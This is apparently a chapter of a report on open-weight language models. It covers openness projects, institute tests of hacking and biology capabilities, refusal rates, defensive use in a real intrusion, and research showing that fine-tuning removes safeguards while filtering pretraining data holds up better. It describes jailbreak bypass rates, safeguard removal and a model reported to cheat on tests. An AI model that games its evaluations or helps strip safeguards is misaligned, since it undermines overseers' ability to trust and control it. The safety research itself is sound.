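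### BLOOM, OLMo 3 and Apertus

A few projects publish enough for outsiders to study how a model came about.

| | BLOOM | OLMo 3, 32-billion version | Apertus, 70-billion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | July 2022 | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Who paid | The French government, with volunteer labour | Ai2, an American nonprofit | Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre |
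| Chips for the main training run | 384 A100s | Up to 1,024 H100s | Up to 4,096 GH200s |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage | 15 trillion tokens, with 2 trillion more for version 1.5 |
| Cost of computing | A grant worth about €3 million | $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour | About $13 million at $3 per GPU-hour, by the rule for estimating training |
| Languages | 46, and 13 programming languages | Mainly English | More than 1,800 in the training text |
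| What the project released | Weights with limits on use, code and part of the data | Weights from every stage, code, data and training logs | Weights, code and data |

BLOOM showed that a public project could train a model about as large as the best commercial ones of the time. Hugging Face coordinated the BigScience researchers, who trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They wanted an alternative to commercial models, which then worked mostly in English. BigScience later produced BLOOMZ, a version that follows instructions in many languages, and other developers used BLOOM in chatbots. BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest because newer, much smaller models perform better.

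OLMo 3 comes closest to the commercial open-weight models. The improved 3.1 version of its reasoning model scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. On PhD-level science questions, it scored 57.5% and Qwen 3 scored 67.3%. Ettinger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on about a sixth as much text as Qwen 3. They also published a 150-billion-token sample of their data for people who cannot afford to train on trillions of tokens.

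The $2.75 million covers 56 days on the main cluster, spent mostly applying methods the team had already worked out. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a fuller account of the OLMo 3 family. The final training runs for all its models took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Generating artificial training text took a further 4.9 million hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer. Frontier's chips differ from H100s, so the two figures can't be added directly, but the public contribution was clearly large.

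Other researchers have used Ai2's work, including a team that tested mixing specialist text into pretraining. The team could not have done that kind of study with a stronger model whose training data was secret.

The Swiss team instead aimed to make Apertus a model that public bodies could inspect and run themselves. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre in Lugano that trained Apertus, reports that the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive documents, and that journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also take in images and audio.

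Apertus has also helped people build models for languages that large companies serve poorly. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, including Romansh, a small national language of Switzerland. AI Singapore adapted it for several Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes the project's Leslie Teo, who chose Apertus because the researchers needed to know exactly what data went into it. SEA-LION has adapted other models too, so it did not depend on Apertus, but it shows how people can use a public model in ways its developers had not arranged.

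Openness limits a model's quality. Apertus's developers avoided data that they could not use openly and lawfully, and Ibrahim quotes an engineer's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Liip, a Zurich software company that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions, had not used it for clients by September 2026, mainly because its answers strayed too often from the documents it was given. These data restrictions don't explain the whole gap, since OLMo 3 is also fully open and does far better than Apertus at mathematics and coding. OLMo 3 had extensive training in step-by-step reasoning, which the first Apertus lacked.

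### The computing gap

Publishing weights spares researchers the cost of pretraining, but they still have to find their own computers. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of each type of model is spread across institutions, on a scale from 0, where all institutions have equal shares, to 1, where a single institution accounts for all the use. Older, much smaller language models such as BERT score about 0.81, largely because a few institutions publish most of the papers. By 2026, the scores for small open models and closed models had both fallen to about 0.82, while the score for open models with more than 70 billion parameters was still 0.90.

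By this measure, small open models have spread no more evenly than paid APIs. The weights are free, but poorer institutions still need a decent GPU or a hosting company to run even a small open model, whereas they can use an API with just a laptop and a modest budget.

In 2025, a country whose share of papers using open-weight language models was ten percentage points higher had, on average, a 32% higher income per person. Chinese researchers have used such models in 68% of their papers since 2023, Indian researchers in 39% and Brazilian researchers in 23%. In Bangladesh the figure was 31%, but 80% of papers used models from the BERT era. Those models are also free to download, so researchers in poorer countries do benefit from published weights, but mainly from older ones. Wealth may not be the cause of these differences, since countries also differ in what their researchers study.

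The gap is widest for research on pretraining. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of text for pretraining, trained more than 7,000 tiny models, which took about 6,600 GPU-hours. It also trained ten models with 4 billion parameters to check whether the results held at larger sizes, which took another 17,000 GPU-hours. Including failed jobs and preliminary work, the project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, or $153,000 at $3 an hour. That would be a large part of many university grants, even though a 4-billion-parameter model is tiny by commercial standards.

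Scientists in general use much smaller models than companies build. Trišović and colleagues found that the average new model in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average one that scientists adopted. Papers that used larger models appeared in more prestigious journals and attracted more citations. This might mean that larger models produce better science, but well-funded laboratories would probably publish in more prestigious journals whatever models they used.

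Public computing programmes are the obvious remedy, and all three projects in the table used them. They can also serve researchers who never train a model. With version 1.5, CSCS began running Apertus for Swiss academics, who can use it without their own GPUs. But public supercomputers are scarce. Apertus already takes up a significant share of the available Swiss capacity, which leaves less for climate scientists and smaller AI projects. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that people disagree about whether this is the best use of that capacity.

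### Models that outsiders cannot study

Researchers who use open weights depend on a few companies to keep publishing them. In Dong and colleagues' count, about two-thirds of the papers that used an open model used one from Meta. But nearly all of the best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026). If these companies stopped publishing weights, researchers could still repeat their old experiments, but their new findings would gradually become less relevant to the systems that most people use.

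The models whose internals researchers can examine already lag somewhat behind the most powerful ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders run safety studies on a model close to the frontier. But the most common model sizes in published language research are 7 and 8 billion parameters. A method for reading the internals of a model that size may fail on one hundreds of times larger, and if the larger model is closed, only its developer can find out. OLMo and Apertus don't solve this problem, since both are well behind the frontier.

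Closed models can be difficult to study even from the outside. Developers filter some requests about biology, chemistry and nuclear physics to prevent misuse, and the filters inevitably block some legitimate scientists too. Dong and colleagues write that only large corporations get access to unfiltered versions. Restricting access is reasonable to prevent a biological attack, but it leaves independent researchers unable to verify much of what a developer says about its models' most dangerous capabilities.

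### Legal protection for testers

Safety testers try to make a model misbehave, which the terms of closed services usually forbid. A company could close a tester's account or even sue. Dong and colleagues point to a 2024 proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which 23 researchers asked companies to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in minutes, which stops the research.

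A researcher who tests a downloaded model has no account for the developer to suspend, but may still break the licence. For instance, Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbids using the model to create malware and makes no clear exception for researchers testing whether it will do so. A lawsuit over such a test seems unlikely, though a cautious university lawyer might advise against running it. OLMo 3 and Apertus avoid this problem because their licence, Apache 2.0, comes with no such policy.

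## Tests of dangerous capabilities in open models

Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the independent testing of how people could misuse open models. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. In 2026 both institutes found that the best open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking. There is less evidence on biology, and it is older. Nobody has good figures on how much harm people have done with open models.

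### How testers measure misuse potential

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three main methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. In an automated assessment, a program gives the model tasks and scores the results, which makes it easy to compare many models. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many in each group complete a task. A trial comes closest to measuring marginal risk, because the group without the model shows what people can manage anyway. But it takes months, by which time developers have released better models.

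Most hacking tests are automated, since a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked. Success in a laboratory cannot be checked this way, so biology tests rely mostly on written questions.

To measure capability lag, testers look for a closed model that scores about the same as the open one and count the months between their release dates. If an open model from June does as well as a closed one from February, the lag is four months. The measured lag depends heavily on the tasks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it also published scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 (49.5% to 46.9%), but it was far behind on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real software (42.2% to 66.7%). OpenAI's closed GPT-5 outscored gpt-oss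 on both tests, with 73.5% on Cybench and 65.6% on CVE-Bench.

Testers also have to decide whether to keep safeguards on. They test a closed model without its usual filters to find out what it can do, and with them to find out whether it will help a stranger.

A model may fail a test of dangerous capabilities because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, so a high score is more informative than a low one. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

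### The lag in hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

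GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The result is least certain at the expert level, where it matters most, because eight tasks are too few to compare two models precisely.

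AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models at hacking. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but V4-Pro only on the short tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few networks. A model may also stall either because it cannot break into the next machine or because it has lost track of a long plan.

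The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated runs are little help with a step the model never completes. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights privately would have different costs.

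CAISI reached a similar estimate with different tasks, after downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. CAISI's lower estimate is more convincing because developers cannot train on a private test, even by accident.

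AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have done so within months. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits, or attacks that use a software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught the model breaking instructions in some tests. Automated scores can overstate a model's ability if the scoring program checks only the answer.

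In December, AISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which had represented the closed frontier in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) lists some of these defences, including antivirus software on every machine. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi as Moonshot offers it.

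Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish two similar models. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so "comparable" is a fair but loose description.

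Moonshot announced cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), but the model could still match Mythos 5 on these networks.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
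| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects combined | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Exploit count in Blanco | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to announcement, about 5 to weights |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to announcement, 5 to weights |

Testers count these lags from one public announcement or release to another. The lags would be longer if they counted from the day a closed developer first had a model working internally.

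### A short lag and a wide gap

In July 2026, a joint test by the two institutes suggested that open models are much further behind closed ones than a lag of a few months implies. The institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (CAISI, 2026). The model is given a flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

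The lag and the gap measure different things. The lag is how long ago closed models were where the open model is now, and the gap is how far closed models have moved since. Roughly,

gap in points ≈ points closed models gain per month × lag in months.

An open model five months behind closed models is 10 points below them if they gain 2 points a month, and 50 points below if they gain 10 points a month.

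Closed models improved very quickly at exploits in the first half of 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on it, while two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 40.7% and 57.2%. If a closed model in February would have scored about the same as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3's 32.2% falls between the closed models of February and those of April. That would put Kimi K3 three to five months behind when it came out in July, though its score was still 44 points below the leaders'. This estimate of the lag is rough, because CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a February model on several tests combined, and GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports.

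AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model six months behind the leading models can complete tasks only about 40% as long.

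Some abilities also appear suddenly. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for 20 on average. A model that reliably comes close to such an exploit still scores zero on this measure, so a modest improvement could raise its score a lot.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten, and the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model, since a one-in-ten success rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. In a real network, though, each failed attempt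 might alert the defenders.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If Moonshot trained it on outputs from Claude, as an American official alleged, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block requests for it. This explanation is plausible but speculative, and even if it is true, the obstacle did not last long, given how Kimi K3.1 Pro performed a few months later.

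Access to the best closed models gives network defenders a real advantage because the gap is wide, but the advantage will not last because the lag is short. Martin cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

### Whether the models refuse

A model's dangerous capabilities matter less if it refuses harmful requests, but most open models in these tests helped readily. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. According to Martin, a successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and each failure cost the same amount, one success on the easiest network cost about $140 in total.

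GLM-5.2's refusals would probably stop only users who state a malicious purpose. CAISI found that the model refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests written to be openly malicious, but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad intention. This difference in wording probably explains why the safety nonprofit SaferAI got a different result. It found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

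SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. But SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many of the tasks.

Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it chose both the attacks and the comparison in which its own models did well. Fasano and colleagues note that an independent assessment by CAISI, published twelve days earlier, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking. But the exact bypass rates and the claim that Claude resisted every attack come from Anthropic alone.

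The safeguards of closed models can also be defeated. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers of closed models can at least repair the safeguards, whereas an open model's refusals mainly protect against people who don't modify the model.

### Biology

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the version that the public would download, and also trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. These copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its threshold for high risk.

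Zhang reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not advance them substantially.

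The method is good because it tests what a model could become after release. However, the conclusion rests on a comparison between gpt-oss and the models of August 2025, so it does not show that any later model is safe. OpenAI also wanted to publish the model, and its researchers could try only the training methods they knew about. In addition, answering questions about laboratory work correctly is not the same as doing the work.

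In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do biology laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. They reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

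This trial is the best evidence that a chatbot doesn't turn a beginner into a competent virologist, at least with the models of that time. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if it roughly tripled the completion rate. The results also don't cover trained biologists, who might get stuck in different places and make better use of advice.

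The trial's relevance to open models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. If the lag in general ability is about six months, open models caught up with the trial's models around the end of 2025. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from December 2025, and developers have since released stronger open models. A null result with weaker models is somewhat reassuring, but a stronger model might correct the very mistakes that held the novices back.

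The published tests of 2026 models mainly measure whether a model will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the replies for willingness and detail but did not check whether they were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as dangerous, even though it might set an attacker back. Repeating the trial with a current open model would be far more useful than another set of written questions.

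### Defensive use

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the most detailed account of defenders relying on an open model. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the company's network, stole credentials and moved between its servers over a weekend. Staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Hugging Face staff first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, and it helped them reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's use of a Chinese model drew more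 attention than the attack.

Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but its account of the incident is restrained. The company says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed services, and it advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

SC Media quotes a practitioner at the security firm Suzu Labs with a similar experience, who still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give approved defenders access to more capable models, which could solve part of the problem. But a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply. Even an approved company may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its passwords and customer records to an outside service.

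Open models also do well in tests of defensive work. Graphistry, which makes investigation software, tested models on 59 problems in analysing security incidents. GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model and as many as some closed set-ups, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Claude Opus solved 35, though some of the difference may be because it ran inside Graphistry's own software. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at detecting vulnerabilities.

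GLM-5.2 was much further behind at building exploits, scoring less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. This suggests that in mid-2026 an open model was a closer substitute for a closed one in defensive work than in the hardest parts of an attack. That is good news for defenders, but attackers look for vulnerabilities too, and GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of the gap in building exploits by the autumn.

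Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. The Next Web reports his point that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. Hugging Face had AI engineers and its own servers, but most organisations have neither. Simpler tools may help them more, such as Cisco's open-weight models built specifically to find vulnerabilities in code.

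### Recorded harm

None of these tests measures real-world harm. In AISI's networks, the model starts with access, a route to the goal always exists, and nobody is watching. The model isn't penalised for setting off alarms on "The Last Ones", and AISI cautions that even success on the newer networks doesn't necessarily mean that a model could get through a well-defended one. Real attackers also have to choose a victim, avoid capture and turn their access into money. The tests show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network by itself, but they can't be used to predict how many such attacks will happen.

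The public record of attacks is also a poor guide, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face published its account, it had a record of thousands of the intruder's actions but still did not know which model had produced them. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. If an attacker runs an open model privately, no developer has logs that could identify it, so investigators would attribute few attacks to open models even if such attacks were common. Blanco notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, but this counts only against predictions of immediate and obvious disaster.

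Incident reports would be more useful if investigators stated which model an attacker used, how they identified it, and what it did that ordinary hacking tools could not. They should also report the cases in which they could not identify the model, because a count of attacks traced to particular models is hard to interpret without the number that could not be traced.

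## Experiments on whether safeguards survive modification

Most of those tests used models as their developers released them, but some people modify the weights to remove safeguards or to build a custom model. Either kind of change can weaken a model's refusals, and researchers have not found a defence that withstands every attack. The most durable defence so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

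### Why refusals are fragile

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes how the model replies to certain requests, so a model trained on text about explosives still contains that information after it learns to decline questions about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Further training can make the model use those abilities again without teaching it anything new.

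In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the model to classify a request as harmful or harmless. They then applied the probe unchanged to the new versions.

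The probe still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with at least 97.7% accuracy at the end of the user's request in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. Fine-tuning had apparently left the distinction intact but disrupted whatever turns it into a refusal. The probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar account, which would also explain why lost refusals can be recovered.

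Researchers have managed to remove the safeguards from every open model they have tested thoroughly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways and graded their replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly helpful). With the most damaging modification, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping most of its general ability. Many users don't have to modify a model themselves because, as Casper and colleagues note, others have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

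### Accidental loss in custom models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made it widely known that fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's refusals with *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They weakened GPT-3.5's refusals by training it on a handful of harmful examples, and found that ordinary, harmless data could also weaken refusals, though less.

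The 138 fine-tunes show more clearly when this happens. In one case, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,600 examples from the dataset Stanford used for Alpaca. The original model declined to explain how to rob a bank, but the fine-tuned version began planning the robbery. After the same amount of training on mathematics word problems, the model still declined.

That contrast held fairly well across the seven main models. The researchers trained each one three times on every dataset with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds small matrices to the model. The Alpaca data weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes. A similar collection of general instructions with answers did so in 18, and one about programming did so in 15. Mathematics problems weakened refusals in only three, all from the same model, and medical exam questions in none. General instructions may do more harm because they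 train a model to start answering whatever the user asks. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes related work in which researchers selected harmless examples whose internal representations in the model were similar to those of harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened the model's safety.

A hospital still cannot assume that exam questions are safe training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same medical questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Cao and colleagues had found unaffected. The two teams used partly different sets of harmful requests, and small differences in training can also affect the results. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended a median of 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and 26 points apart in one case.

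Shorter training does not reliably preserve refusals. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 percentage points, 9 of them in the first eighth of training. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before modification, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instructions, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

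### Small models adapted to medicine, law and finance

A custom model for a clinic or a law firm may be much smaller than these. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using one consumer graphics card for about 16 weeks. The study covered three fields, clean or deliberately misleading training data, and four training methods, with each combination run three times per model, for 216 runs in total.

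Paramkusham tested each model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models often answer fluently but falsely. He also gave each model 200 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained none of 24 refusal phrases. The table gives the results for ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, averaged over the three repetitions.

| Model and measure | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
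| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| TinyLlama 1B, TruthfulQA score | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B, harmful requests not refused | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

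The effects depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemma lost the most truthfulness, while Meta's Llama became slightly more truthful after training on law or finance. Gemma also had the largest drop in refusals, failing to refuse about 24 of the 200 requests after medical training, up from 3. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before the training, so an organisation that chose it for its small size would have started with an unsafe model. Misleading training data made no consistent difference to truthfulness or refusals.

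Across Gemma and Llama, the share of requests the models didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 points, far less than in most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes on instructions. One likely reason is that many of the training examples were multiple-choice or classification exercises. Another possible reason is that Paramkusham trained the models on text in one layout and tested them in the chat layout their developers had used, so the training may have affected chat behaviour less. The study doesn't show that small models are safer to adapt. Paramkusham also ran no significance tests, and a reply without a refusal phrase may still be useless to a criminal.

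Three attempts to protect refusals failed. Training on preferences between pairs of answers had almost no effect, because the model barely learned from them. Combining the custom model with a separately trained safety adapter left refusals roughly unchanged but lowered Gemma's truthfulness by another 4 points. Mixing safety conversations into the training data raised the share of requests not refused by an average of 9.6 points. In three runs of this method on Gemma with the same financial data, that share was 2%, 15% and 69.5%.

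The safety conversations were probably the cause. Most of the answers in that dataset are helpful replies rather than refusals, and training Gemma on them alone raised its share from 1.5% to 24.5%. Paramkusham suggests using examples of refusals instead, which is sensible but untested here. Because results varied widely between runs, a builder has to test the finished model rather than rely on a good result from an earlier run with the same settings.

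### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would be safer if it had never read dangerous material. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first searched every document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, and about 92% passed. A small language model could then review the rest, although the strictest version of the filter discarded them all. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour. This was less than 1% of the computing used for training.

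The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps.

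Filtering lasts longer because the attacker has to teach the model a subject, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and the attacker only has to make the model use it. Teaching takes many more examples, and good ones may be hard to get. Computing is a minor obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or roughly $230 at late-November rental prices. But the attack also relied on an existing collection of specialist papers, chosen to be fairly harmless. That collection and its accompanying tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much it would cost to assemble a dangerous collection, or how well a model would learn from a poor one.

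Filtering fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only if given the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did badly without the summary but well when given it, because they could still read and reason. An AI agent with a search tool could find such papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little. That seems right when one paper contains the answer, but less so when the user needs help combining information from many papers.

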